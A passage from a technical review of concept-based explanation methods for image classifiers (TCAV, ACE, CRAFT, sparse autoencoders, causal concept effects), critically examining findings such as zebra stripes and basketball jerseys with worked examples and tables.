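Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated part of the work with FastCAV, their faster method, which computes a CAV from average activations instead of training a classifier. They used an ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet and the same layers as the original paper, and also ran the usual support vector machine for comparison.

The colour and stripe findings recurred. With either way of computing the CAV, red was the most important of four colours for fire engines and ladybugs. Blue influenced "police van" and stripes influenced "zebra". FastCAV's scores varied less from run to run in most cases. The repetition did not cover the gender, race, dumbbell and dogsled findings, which have the most serious rival explanations, so it does not support them.

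The repetition shows that the results don't depend on the support vector machine. In Inception-v3, the CAVs from the two methods had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two support vector machine CAVs for the same concept, computed with different random pictures, averaged only 0.34, an instability that Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute partly to randomness in how the support vector machine trains. The repetition is less informative about the choice of pictures, because misleading "red" or "striped" pictures would distort both methods' results in much the same way.

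In one of their new results, "striped" and the more sensible "polka-dotted" both scored higher than "zigzagged" for ladybugs in later layers. Schmalwasser and colleagues guess that blades of grass in many ladybug photographs caused the high "striped" score. If they are right, which they may be, grass could also be contributing to the "striped" score for zebras, since zebras stand in grass too. This would be easy to miss because zebras are expected to score high on "striped".

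The zebra result is also weaker outside GoogLeNet. *GCAV* reports ordinary TCAV scores for zebras in three ImageNet networks, averaged over their layers, with CAVs trained against random pictures:

| Network | Striped | Zigzagged | Dotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.783 | 0.647 | 0.463 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.593 | 0.578 | 0.470 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.601 | 0.618 | 0.484 |

Stripes score clearly highest only in GoogLeNet. In ResNet50V2 the gap between stripes and zigzags is tiny, and in MobileNetV2 zigzags score highest. This is not a failed replication, because these scores are not relative and averaging over layers may hide a clear lead in some layers. But the best-known TCAV finding is partly specific to GoogLeNet, a network from 2015.

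### What a layer encodes

Kim and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the linear classifiers behind the CAVs at different layers of GoogLeNet. Accuracy was high at every layer for colours, but for objects and people it was lower in the early layers and rose in the later ones. They interpret this pattern as a rough guide to where in the network each concept becomes available, and it agrees with earlier work that visualized what layers respond to.

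High accuracy shows that a layer encodes a concept, but not that the network uses it. The simplest reason is that the accuracy doesn't depend on the class being studied. At a given layer, the classifier for red has the same accuracy for fire engines, zebras and aprons, although red can hardly matter equally to all three. The accuracy also doesn't depend on anything after the chosen layer, so the network could discard the colour information at the next step without changing the accuracy.

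Colour is an extreme case because a weighted sum of the raw pixel values is enough to tell a red picture from a blue one. High accuracy in the first layers therefore requires only that the network has kept the colour information. The rise in accuracy is more informative for objects, since no simple sum of pixels detects a husky. The later layers must have computed something that makes huskies detectable, though possibly to recognise classes other than "dogsled".

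The pattern is less settled for textures. DeepDream images made from texture CAVs in GoogLeNet were clearest around mixed4d, a middle layer, and harder to recognize in later layers. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch, measured CAV accuracy after every pass through the data, and likewise found textures easier to read in the early and middle layers than at the end. The concept "wave" ranked first among the textures in the first of the network's four blocks and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. Yet in their tests of a pretrained ResNet-50, FastCAV's accuracy for textures was 0.98 at the last layer and averaged only 0.89 over all five layers tested. The two ResNet-50 results are hard to reconcile and suggest that "textures early, objects late" is a tendency that can vary even between networks of the same design.

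### Captions as a known answer

None of the findings so far can be checked against a known right answer, so Kim and colleagues built a small test where the answer is known, at least approximately. They wrote a caption into each picture in a set of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. With no noise, the caption always matched the photograph, so every cab carried the word "cab". At a noise level of 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word instead. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

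A network trained on captioned photographs can learn to use the photograph, the caption or both. The noisier the captions, the less they help. Kim and colleagues tested each network on photographs without captions to find out what it had learned to use. If accuracy stayed high, the photograph alone was evidently enough, whereas a collapse meant that the network had been relying on the caption. They then computed TCAV scores for two concepts per class, the photograph and the caption, using captions on otherwise blank pictures to represent the caption concept.

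The scores closely tracked this approximate truth in the two classes the paper reports, cabs and cucumbers. For cabs, the photograph mattered more than the caption in all four networks, even the one that could have relied entirely on captions. This comparison is the paper's best evidence, because it could have shown that the scores were wrong. In the same experiment, 50 people looked at heat maps for these networks and correctly identified which concept mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

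It is unclear how far this result generalizes. The test made only eight comparisons, using two classes and four networks that differ only in their captions. A written word and a photograph are about as different as two concepts can be, so their CAVs have little chance to overlap. The doubtful findings involve concepts that overlap heavily, such as women and kitchens or huskies and snow, and a method could pass the caption test and still confuse those.

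Accuracy on photographs without captions is only an approximate ground truth. It shows whether a network can classify without the caption, but not whether it uses the caption when there is one. A network that had learned to use both the photograph and the caption might score 95% without captions and still classify a cab as a cucumber when the caption was "cucumber". The caption-free test would count this network as one that relies on the photograph, whereas a test with deliberately wrong captions would show that it also uses the caption.

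## Basketball jerseys: discovered concepts and removal tests

TCAV can only score concepts that someone has thought of and collected pictures for, so a researcher who never suspected that basketball jerseys mattered would not test them. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which finds concepts in the class's own photographs instead. ACE cuts the photographs into pieces, groups pieces with similar activations and computes a TCAV score for each group.

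### From photographs to concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception V3 for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, using 50 training photographs per class. For each class, the procedure has five steps:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides every photograph into 15, 50 and then 80 segments, so that some segments show whole objects and others show parts or textures. This gives up to 7,250 segments per class.
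2. The program resizes each segment to the network's input size, fills the area around it with grey and records its activations at a late layer, mixed_8.
3. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the segments into 25 groups by the distance between their activations. The program keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre of each group and drops the rest as outliers.
4. The program discards groups that are too small or come from too few photographs. A lawn in one police van photograph can produce many similar segments, but it is not a common feature of police vans.
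5. The segments in each remaining group serve as the concept images for a TCAV score.

The groups have no names. A person looks at the segments afterwards and decides that a group shows, say, jerseys.

Thirty participants tried to pick the odd one out of six pictures, and they were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups of segments and 97% of the time for hand-labelled Broden concepts. When they described a group in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. These results show that the segments in a group look alike to people, but they don't show that the network's output depends on what the segments share.

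### Jerseys, lettering and asphalt

The highest-scoring concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of 50 training photographs of the class. For "police van", the "Police" lettering and the tyres were important but the asphalt was not, even though it appears in almost every photograph of the class. This shows that being common in a class is not enough to give a concept a high ACE score. ACE also found wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and it is unclear whether the network represents them differently.

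A segment showing a jersey may also show the player's arms or neck, so the concept could partly be "basketball player". This matters because Stock and Cisse had already found that another ImageNet network associated basketball with black people. The ranking is based on TCAV scores, so it does not show that jerseys had a larger effect than the ball.

### Adding, removing and stitching

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested how the concepts affected the network's predictions. They took 1,000 validation photographs from the same 100 classes, matched each segment to the most similar concept, and added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores. The five highest-scoring concepts were enough to recover roughly 80% of the network's original accuracy. Removing those five caused errors on more than 80% of the photographs that the network had classified correctly.

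A third test used images made by pasting segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background, with 100 images per class. The network classified more than 80% of the images correctly for 20 classes, including "zebra", and over 40% correctly for more than half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time (the paper mistakenly gives 0.001%). Because the segments were placed at random, the network evidently needs little of an object's overall shape to recognize many classes.

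Adding and stitching test whether the concepts are sufficient for the network to produce the right answer, while removal tests whether they are necessary. A concept can be sufficient without being necessary. If either a jersey or a ball is enough for "basketball", removing only one would leave the answer unchanged, but removing both would change it. The main removal result is for five concepts together, so it does not show that the network needs any particular one of them.

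The altered images are also unlike anything in ImageNet. Removing five concepts can take out most of the object, and the outline of the gap may affect the network. Ghorbani and colleagues also removed concepts in random and reverse order, which partly controls for this because those images have gaps too. But the gaps may differ in size and position between orders, and a gap where a van was is likely to reduce accuracy more than one of the same size in the sky.

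This objection applies less to the stitching results, since strange images would normally cause errors, and the network often classified these correctly. However, the network has to assign one of 1,000 classes, and few besides "zebra" fit an image that contains only zebra skin. Some of the coarser segments may also show most of the object. A correct classification of a nearly complete lionfish on a blank background would reveal little about which features of a lionfish matter.

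Grey filling also causes problems earlier, when ACE groups the segments. *CRAFT*, discussed below, and *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) both warn that the filling can introduce artefacts. In the industrial images studied in *SPACE*, resizing the segments also hid whether a hole was small and harmless or large enough to be a defect.

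### A necessary concept with zero sensitivity

A more basic problem with ACE is that its ranking does not match its definition of importance. Ghorbani and colleagues call a concept important if "its presence is necessary for the true prediction of samples in that class", but they rank concepts by TCAV, which measures only whether slightly more of the concept would raise the logit. If the logit has levelled off, a concept can be necessary even though more of it would not raise the logit, as in the earlier example of the zebra's stripes.

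Suppose the amount of a concept in an image is $a$ and the logit is $\min(a, 1)$. At $a = 1.5$ the derivative is 0, but removing the concept (setting $a = 0$) lowers the logit from 1 to 0. If every photograph of the class had $a = 1.5$, the TCAV score would be 0 even though the logit depends entirely on the concept.

The derivative can also be positive when there is nothing to remove. If the logit equals $a$, the amount of the concept in the image, the derivative is 1 even when the image contains none of it. In a third case, the concept affects the logit only above a threshold.

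| Logit | Amount of the concept | Derivative | Rise after a push of 1 | Fall after removing the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(a, 1)$ | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\max(a - 1, 0)$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

How often a concept's effect on the logit levels off in Inception V3 is unknown. This cannot happen if only a weighted sum follows the chosen layer, but several nonlinear steps come after mixed_8. The removal test suggests that ACE's top concepts, taken together, mattered to the output, but it can't identify necessary concepts that ACE ranked too low because their effect had levelled off.

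### A bigger push

One response is to take a step of a definite size. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, call their version RCAV (Robust Concept Activation Vectors). It adds $\alpha$ times the CAV to an image's activations and records the change in the class's probability:

$$s = p_k\big(f_l(x) + \alpha v_C^l\big) - p_k\big(f_l(x)\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ as a function of the activations, and $\alpha$ was 10 in the experiments. This handles the threshold case in the table but not the first case, because pushing further towards a concept whose effect has levelled off changes nothing. RCAV's score for a whole class counts a change of exactly zero as positive, but TCAV's does not. If all the photographs were like the first row and no other logit changed, RCAV would give the highest possible score and TCAV the lowest, and neither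 score would measure the effect of removing the concept.

Pfau and colleagues tested RCAV on an Inception-v3 network trained on images of lymph node tissue. They had increased the contrast of the cancerous tissue in the training images so that the network could learn to use contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and measured how much the network's prediction changed. RCAV's ranking of the images had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking by actual change (1 is perfect agreement), while TCAV's had a correlation of −0.09, no better than chance.

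This comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV because it uses the early layer where TCAV did worst. TCAV ordered 45% of image pairs correctly at that layer, compared with 68% to 70% at the three later layers tested. RCAV was still clearly better, with between 83% and 92% correct at all four layers.

Pfau and colleagues attribute the difference to the finite step, which can capture curvature in the response that a derivative misses. Their own figures make this explanation doubtful. As the step grew from 0.1 to 1 to 10, the average change in probability grew in exact proportion, from 0.00002 to 0.0002 to 0.002. The average response was therefore close to a straight line, and a derivative of the probability would have done nearly as well. RCAV may have done better mainly because it uses the probability instead of the logit, or because the version of TCAV in the comparison uses only the angle between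 the gradient and the CAV and so ignores the gradient's magnitude.

In GoogLeNet, TCAV with its usual t-test found a significant effect for every tested pair of concept and ImageNet class that should be unrelated, namely colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". RCAV found none after correction for multiple tests. Most of this improvement came from a stricter statistical test, which compares the score with scores from CAVs trained on shuffled labels. For the shark, before correction, RCAV's false positive rate was 13% with the stricter test and 93% with a t-test. The apron results count as false positives only if GoogLeNet ignores colour in aprons, which is an assumption.

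### Adding up the whole path

Another response is to follow the logit or probability all the way from a starting point without the concept. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, do this with integrated conceptual sensitivity. The user picks a baseline, such as a white image, and the method averages the sensitivity to the concept along the straight line from the baseline's activations $a'$ to the image's activations $a$. It then multiplies the average by the distance travelled in the concept's direction:

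$$\text{ICS} = \big((a - a') \cdot v_C\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a' + t(a - a')\big) \cdot v_C \, dt$$

In the first row of the table, the slope is 1 along two thirds of the path from 0 to 1.5 and 0 along the rest. The average slope is therefore 2/3, and 2/3 × 1.5 = 1, which equals the loss from removing the concept.

The baseline can also be the image's own activations moved back along the CAV, $a' = a - \lambda v_C$. The formula then reduces to the difference in output, $h_k(a) - h_k(a')$, which requires no gradient. This is a removal test inside the network, and its result depends on $\lambda$. In the same example, moving back by 0.3 gives 0, moving back by 1 gives 0.5 and moving back by 1.5 gives 1. There is no general rule for how far back to move the activations to represent the image without the concept.

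Schrouff and colleagues tested the basketball class again, using 100 photographs and the last layer of another ImageNet network, EfficientNet-B3. The ordinary TCAV score was 1 for the ball, the hoop, the floor and the jersey, so it could not rank them. Integrated sensitivity ranked the ball first, then the hoop, then the floor and the jersey. ACE had ranked the jersey above the ball, though it used a different network, layer and set of concept pictures. These results are not enough to show that ImageNet networks in general recognise basketball by the jerseys.

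The two papers also describe the photographs differently. Schrouff and colleagues mention many basketball images that contain only the ball, which is surprising if 48 out of 50 contain a jersey. Both descriptions could be right, because if 4% of some 1,300 training images had no jersey, there would be about 50 such images.

Concepts for perceived race and gender had TCAV scores of 0.91 and 0.85, but their integrated sensitivities were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. The integrated sensitivity result is weak evidence against racial bias in the network. The classifier used to derive the race CAV was only 75% accurate, compared with about 99% for the ball and the other game concepts, and a poorly estimated direction can make a real effect look small. Schrouff and colleagues warn that the result does not prove the absence of bias.

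In one study, 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners predicted whether an ImageNet network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% with concept scores for the whole class, and 82% when they also saw scores for each picture. Many of the pictures were borderline cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey, for which class-wide scores are unlikely to help much.

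### Removing concepts from the activations

Later discovery methods measure removal more directly. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, replaced ACE's grey-filled segments with rectangular crops, which are closer to the images that modern networks see in training. They stack the crops' activations into a table $A$ and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

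$$A \approx U W^{\mathsf T}$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one concept, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept one crop contains. A crop might be 2 parts "saw blade" and 0.5 parts "vegetation". Unlike an ACE segment, which belongs to one group, a crop can contain several concepts. For the class "chain saw" in a ResNet50, the discovered concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

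To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies all the amounts in $U$ by random numbers between 0 and 1, feeds the resulting activations through the rest of the network and records the output $Y$. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. The numerator is how much the output still varies, on average, when only concept $i$ is free to change. In the $\min(a, 1)$ example the output varies between 0 and 1 as the multiplier changes, so the index is positive even though the derivative is 0. But variance has no sign, and a concept that lowers the class's output can score as high as one that raises it.

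On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in the order of their Sobol indices lowered the output faster than removing them in the order of their TCAV scores. This test is not independent of the Sobol indices, because they are computed by shrinking the same amounts in $U$ that the test sets to zero. A method that scores concepts by partly removing them should be good at predicting the effect of removing them completely.

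A tougher test is whether the explanations help people predict what a network will do. CRAFT was better than ACE and all the heat maps tested at helping people spot a bias in a classifier that tells huskies from wolves. For ImageNet's red foxes and kit foxes, people did no better with CRAFT or ACE than with no explanation.

At the last layer, the best measure of removal is known exactly. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, consider a network in which only a weighted sum follows. If an image contains an amount $u_i$ of a concept with direction $v_i$, removing it lowers the logit by

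$$u_i \, (v_i \cdot w_k)$$

where $w_k$ holds the weights of class $k$. They prove that ranking concepts by this quantity gives the best possible result in tests that add or remove concepts one by one. Several existing measures produce this ranking, including integrated gradients and simply removing each concept in turn. The plain derivative gives only $v_i \cdot w_k$ and ignores how much of the concept is there. Suppose a photograph contains 0.1 of "striped", with a sensitivity of 5, and 2 of "savannah", with a sensitivity of 1. The derivative ranks stripes first, but removing the stripes costs 0.5 and removing the savannah costs 2. So a derivative can give the wrong order even if no effect has levelled off.

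One weakness of all these tests is that $UW^{\mathsf T}$ only approximates the real activations. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's approximation. Accuracy on the COCO class "train" fell to 40% before any concept was removed. A removal test that starts from the approximated activations is therefore partly explaining predictions that differ from the classifier's original ones.

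FACE, a method from Bhusal and colleagues, penalizes approximations that change the network's output probabilities. On ten ImageNet classes with ResNet-34, it scored 0.89 for removing concepts, compared with 0.75 for CRAFT. A higher score means that accuracy falls faster. For rabbits, FACE ranked the fur on the body first, while CRAFT ranked the head first. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that networks need not use the features people expect. They may be right, but the two methods also divide the activations into different concepts, so the rankings may differ partly because the concepts have different boundaries.

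ConEx, a method by Elisha and colleagues, avoids filled-in segments when computing a CAV, because the edges of the filling contaminate the activations. It passes the segment's outline through the network along with the image and discards activations from outside the outline. But it measures a concept's importance by setting the pixels in the concept's region to zero, which can create the same kind of artificial edge.

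### Sparse autoencoders

Much of the newest work finds concepts with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of many directions, called features, most of which are unused for any one image. As with ACE, a person has to look at the images that activate a feature and decide what it represents.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a ResNet-18 adapted to Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. To suppress a feature, Flovik permanently reduced the final-layer weights on the activations most associated with it. Suppressing the main "church" feature brought accuracy on churches close to zero and hardly affected the other classes. This shows that the edit works, but it reveals little about how the network recognises churches, because Flovik chose the feature for being strongly active on church images,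 which makes it close to a stand-in for the class itself.

Both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps activated a "tower" feature, but suppressing it reduced accuracy only for petrol pumps. Flovik attributes this to churches having other recognisable features, such as stained glass and steeples, which let the network do without the tower. If that is right, a removal test alone would make towers look irrelevant to churches, even if a tower were often enough for the network to classify an image as a church. The edit is also fairly imprecise, because it weakens the same weights for every image and impairs other features that share those activations.

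Some studies instead test the link between the image and the feature. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) starts with a blank image and adds patches of the original to find which ones make a feature active. The features come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and the autoencoders were trained on ImageNet patches. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) change one attribute in an image and check whether the matching features respond in the expected direction. These tests help establish that a "striped" feature responds to stripes, but they do not show that any class's output depends on that feature.

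Researchers can also build the concepts into the network. *FaCT* (2025) describes ImageNet models in which each concept's contribution to a logit can be read directly. Explaining 80% of the positive contribution to one logit takes far fewer concepts than are active in the image. The drawback is that this explains a specially built model, not the ordinary ResNet-50 that someone may already be using.

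Removal results can also depend on the autoencoder. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same layer, differing only in their random starting values, and paired their most similar features. Li then removed the two features in each pair separately and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features, while none passed when Li shuffled the partners. Li tested DINOv2 and SigLIP, two general-purpose image encoders, on COCO images, so the figures may not carry over to ImageNet classifiers. But they are a good reason to retrain the autoencoder before concluding that a network depends on a feature such as "tower".

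## Coloured bars and planted artefacts: scores against known effects

Removing a concept from a real photograph leaves a gap or an artificial edge, so it is hard to tell how much of the change in output is due to the concept itself. Researchers can avoid this problem by making two versions of an image themselves, one with the concept and one without. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, used such images to compare TCAV scores with the actual effect of a concept. Been Kim, who co-wrote this criticism of TCAV, was also the first author of the TCAV paper.

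### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues imagine a "bicycle" classifier whose training photographs often show bicycles and cars together. The classifier has learned to ignore the cars, so editing them out would hardly change its output. Photographs with cars still get higher "bicycle" scores on average because they more often contain a bicycle.

Two formulas separate these facts. The first compares images that happen to contain a concept with images that do not:

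$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid C = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid C = 0\big]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, usually a probability, $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. The second formula is the causal concept effect:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)\big]$$

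The do-operator $do(C = 1)$ means adding the concept to every image, whatever else the image contains, instead of selecting images that already have it. Statisticians call the resulting average change in the output an average treatment effect, a term they also use for the effect of a drug in a randomized trial. If the output is a probability, the effect lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that the concept makes no difference on average.

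The subscript $g$ refers to the way the images come about. Goyal and colleagues describe this in two steps:

$$(C_0, \dots, C_k) = h(\epsilon_C), \qquad I = g(C_0, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_I)$$

The function $h$ determines which concepts are present, including their tendency to occur together, and $g$ turns that list of concepts into pixels. The two $\epsilon$ terms represent chance. Between these steps, the do-operator overwrites one entry in the list and leaves the others unchanged. This removes the confounding, because images with an added car then contain bicycles exactly as often as images without one.

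The size of the effect depends on $g$. Researchers can add a car by pasting the same cut-out into every photograph or by photographing the street again with a car parked in it. The pasted car has hard edges and no shadow, and a classifier may respond to either. Two researchers using different methods could therefore correctly measure different effects of "car" on the same network.

Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can change while the rest stay the same, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) connects the concepts through a causal model, so that changing one can change others that depend on it. For example, the effect of age on a face classifier includes the effect of grey hair only if the causal model includes the fact that ageing turns hair grey.

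Researchers still use the causal concept effect as a standard. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, adds a version for a single text, calculated by subtracting the model's output for the original text from its output for the edited text. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) extends the idea from switching a property on or off to changing it gradually in one image.

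### Bars, bathrooms and blonde hair

The simplest images in the comparison show a single red or green bar, either horizontal or vertical. The network has to recognise the bar's orientation, and the concept is its colour. Goyal and colleagues could measure the effect of colour exactly by recolouring each test bar while keeping its position and width the same.

They first made red equally common in both orientations. The effect of colour was zero, and they report a TCAV score of zero. Then they made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 10% of the vertical ones. With enough training data, the network still made the same prediction for a red bar and its green copy, so the effect remained zero. But the TCAV score was 1.0, the highest possible.

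Comparing the outputs for red and green bars without changing any bar's colour also fails to measure the effect of colour. A network that classifies orientation perfectly labels 90% of the red bars and 10% of the green ones "horizontal", a difference of 0.8, even though colour does not affect its output.

In a second test, Goyal and colleagues pasted a cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. They chose these two classes because networks easily confuse them. With easier pairs, the network learned to ignore the object and the effect was zero. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on 365 kinds of scene from the Places dataset and retrained it to tell the two classes apart.

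The third test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and a network that classified faces as women or men. The concept was blonde hair. There are no real pairs of portraits that differ only in hair colour, so Goyal and colleagues changed the colour with StarGAN, an image generator known to do this realistically. The effects for faces are therefore estimates.

In the table, the first class is "horizontal", "bathroom" or "women", and each row is a separately trained network.

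| Images | Concept in first class | Concept in second class | Causal concept effect | Difference without intervention | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Pasted object | 99% | 50% | 0.328 | 0.49 | 0.944 |
| Pasted object | 99% | 1% | 0.694 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
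| Blonde hair | 60% | 40% | 0.049 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| Blonde hair | 99% | 50% | 0.176 | 0.376 | 0.953 |
| Blonde hair | 99% | 1% | 0.523 | 0.752 | 1.000 |

The TCAV column and the causal effects use different scales. A neutral causal effect is 0, but a neutral TCAV score is about 0.5, so a score of 0.76 is only 0.26 above neutral. Rescaling the TCAV scores so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1 would turn the 0.76 for bars into 0.52 and the 0.723 for the pasted object into about 0.45.

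Even after rescaling, a TCAV score does not measure the size of an effect. The object had a positive effect of 0.13, so its score of 0.723 may be reasonable, although Goyal and colleagues describe it as an error. The clear errors are the scores for the bars whose colour had no effect. The zero they report for the balanced bars is also puzzling, since on the usual scale it would mean that red never raised the logit.

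Within each set of images in the table, the TCAV score rises with the causal effect, but so does the imbalance between the classes, so we can't tell from these rows which of the two the score depends on. The bars with 90% and 10% red are more informative because their imbalance was large and their causal effect was zero. They scored 1.0, higher than the 0.96 of a network that did depend on colour.

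### Generating the missing image

Outside such artificial settings, someone has to generate the second image. Goyal and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from a class label, a concept label and some random numbers. Keeping the random numbers the same and changing the concept label gives a matched pair. For bars that were 99% and 1% red, this method estimated an effect of 0.59, close to the true 0.58. A second method, which encodes a real image and regenerates it with the concept label changed, gave 0.30.

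The generator can learn the same confounding as the classifier, for instance by drawing a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that changing the class has a large effect and that changing a meaningless label has none. On coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2, and changing a meaningless label had an effect of 0.003. Failing either check would be a bad sign, but passing both does not prove that the estimates are right. The same applies to the diffusion models that later researchers use to edit photographs.

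*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes the causal concept effect as a quantity estimated with a learned generator. It usually is, but the definition does not require a generator, and the recoloured bars did not need one.

### How a network that ignores colour can score 1.0

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and orientation misled TCAV, but they don't work out how. The following made-up example illustrates one way it could happen, but doesn't reconstruct their network.

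Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is +1 for a horizontal bar and −1 for a vertical one. The second is +1 for red and −1 for green. The "horizontal" logit equals the first activation, so colour has no effect on it, and its gradient is (1, 0) for every image.

Now take the concept images from the unbalanced data, with equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars overall. Of the red bars, 90% are horizontal, so their average orientation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and their average activations are (0.8, 1). The green bars average (−0.8, −1). If the CAV is the difference between the two averages, it is

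$$(0.8, 1) - (-0.8, -1) = (1.6, 2)$$

The sensitivity of every image is then

$$(1, 0) \cdot (1.6, 2) = 1.6$$

The logit's directional derivative along the CAV for "red" is positive, so the TCAV score is 1.0. This CAV points partly towards "horizontal", and the logit responds to that part. Such overlap between CAVs is called entanglement.

With balanced concept images, red and green bars have the same average orientation, so the CAV is (0, 2) and the sensitivity is exactly zero. The strict counting rule would give a TCAV score of 0, which may be how Goyal and colleagues got their zero for the balanced bars.

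The size of the imbalance hardly affects the score in this example. If 60% of the horizontal and 40% of the vertical bars are red, the CAV is (0.4, 2). At 51% and 49%, it is (0.04, 2). In both cases the sensitivity is positive for every image and the score is 1.0. Real networks are less regular than this example, and the 60/40 bars in the experiment scored 0.76.

A classifier that separated red from green by colour alone would avoid this error. Its weights would be (0, 1), at right angles to the gradient, so the sensitivity would be zero. A support vector machine could find this direction in the two-activation layer, because colour separates the two groups perfectly.

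Real classifiers may not do this. *Probing the Probes* finds that classifier CAVs often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. A network that ignores colour may also discard it before the last layers. If the second activation disappeared from the example, a classifier could still predict the colour of 90% of the bars from their orientation. The CAV would then point only towards "horizontal", but its accuracy and TCAV score would both look like good evidence that the network uses red.

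### When averages work better, and when they don't

In other cases, comparing averages works better than training a classifier, as *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows. Suppose a concept raises only the first of two activations, while unrelated noise moves both up and down together. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the noise, which makes it easier to separate examples with the concept from those without it. A classifier therefore gives the second activation a negative weight, although the concept has no effect on it. The difference between the two groups' averages correctly shows a change in only the first activation, apart from sampling error, because the noise averages out.

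In one of Pahde and colleagues' toy examples, the model did not respond to the concept at all. Sensitivity was zero, as it should be, when measured with averages, but depended on the direction of the noise when measured with a classifier. They found these directions using images from only one class, so the concept could not stand in for the class. Their example is therefore compatible with the one with the bars. Averages pick up other concepts that are more common in one group of pictures, while noise can distort a classifier's result even if the groups are balanced.

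They also tested real networks on artificial birds, with ten classes that each differed in a single part, such as a wing or a beak. The other parts were random, so a network had to use the defining part to identify the class. With CAVs computed from averages, the TCAV scores of a VGG16 and an EfficientNet-B0 were correctly as far from 0.5 as possible. Classifier CAVs did less well in these two networks, although every method scored perfectly in a ResNet18. This test can show whether a method misses a concept that matters, but not whether it gives a high score to one that doesn't.

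Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend taking the concept and comparison images from the same class. Otherwise, they warn, the difference between averages mixes the concept with the features that define the class. This works in the bar example: among horizontal bars, the red ones average (1, 1) and the green ones (1, −1), so the CAV is (0, 2) and the false sensitivity disappears. The method is harder to apply to ImageNet, where it would require many pictures of fire engines that are not red. It also removes only the confounding between the concept and the class. If all the red fire engines were photographed in a street and all the white ones in a museum, the CAV would still partly reflect the difference between the two settings.

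### A better result for TCAV

When the concept images are balanced, TCAV can do well even if the network's training images are not balanced. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted dogs into photographs of ten kinds of scene. They trained ten ResNet-50 networks, each starting from ImageNet weights, to recognise the scenes. For the first network, every picture of a bamboo forest contained a dog and no other scene did. They added dogs to one more scene for each later network, so for the tenth, dogs appeared in every scene and did not help tell them apart.

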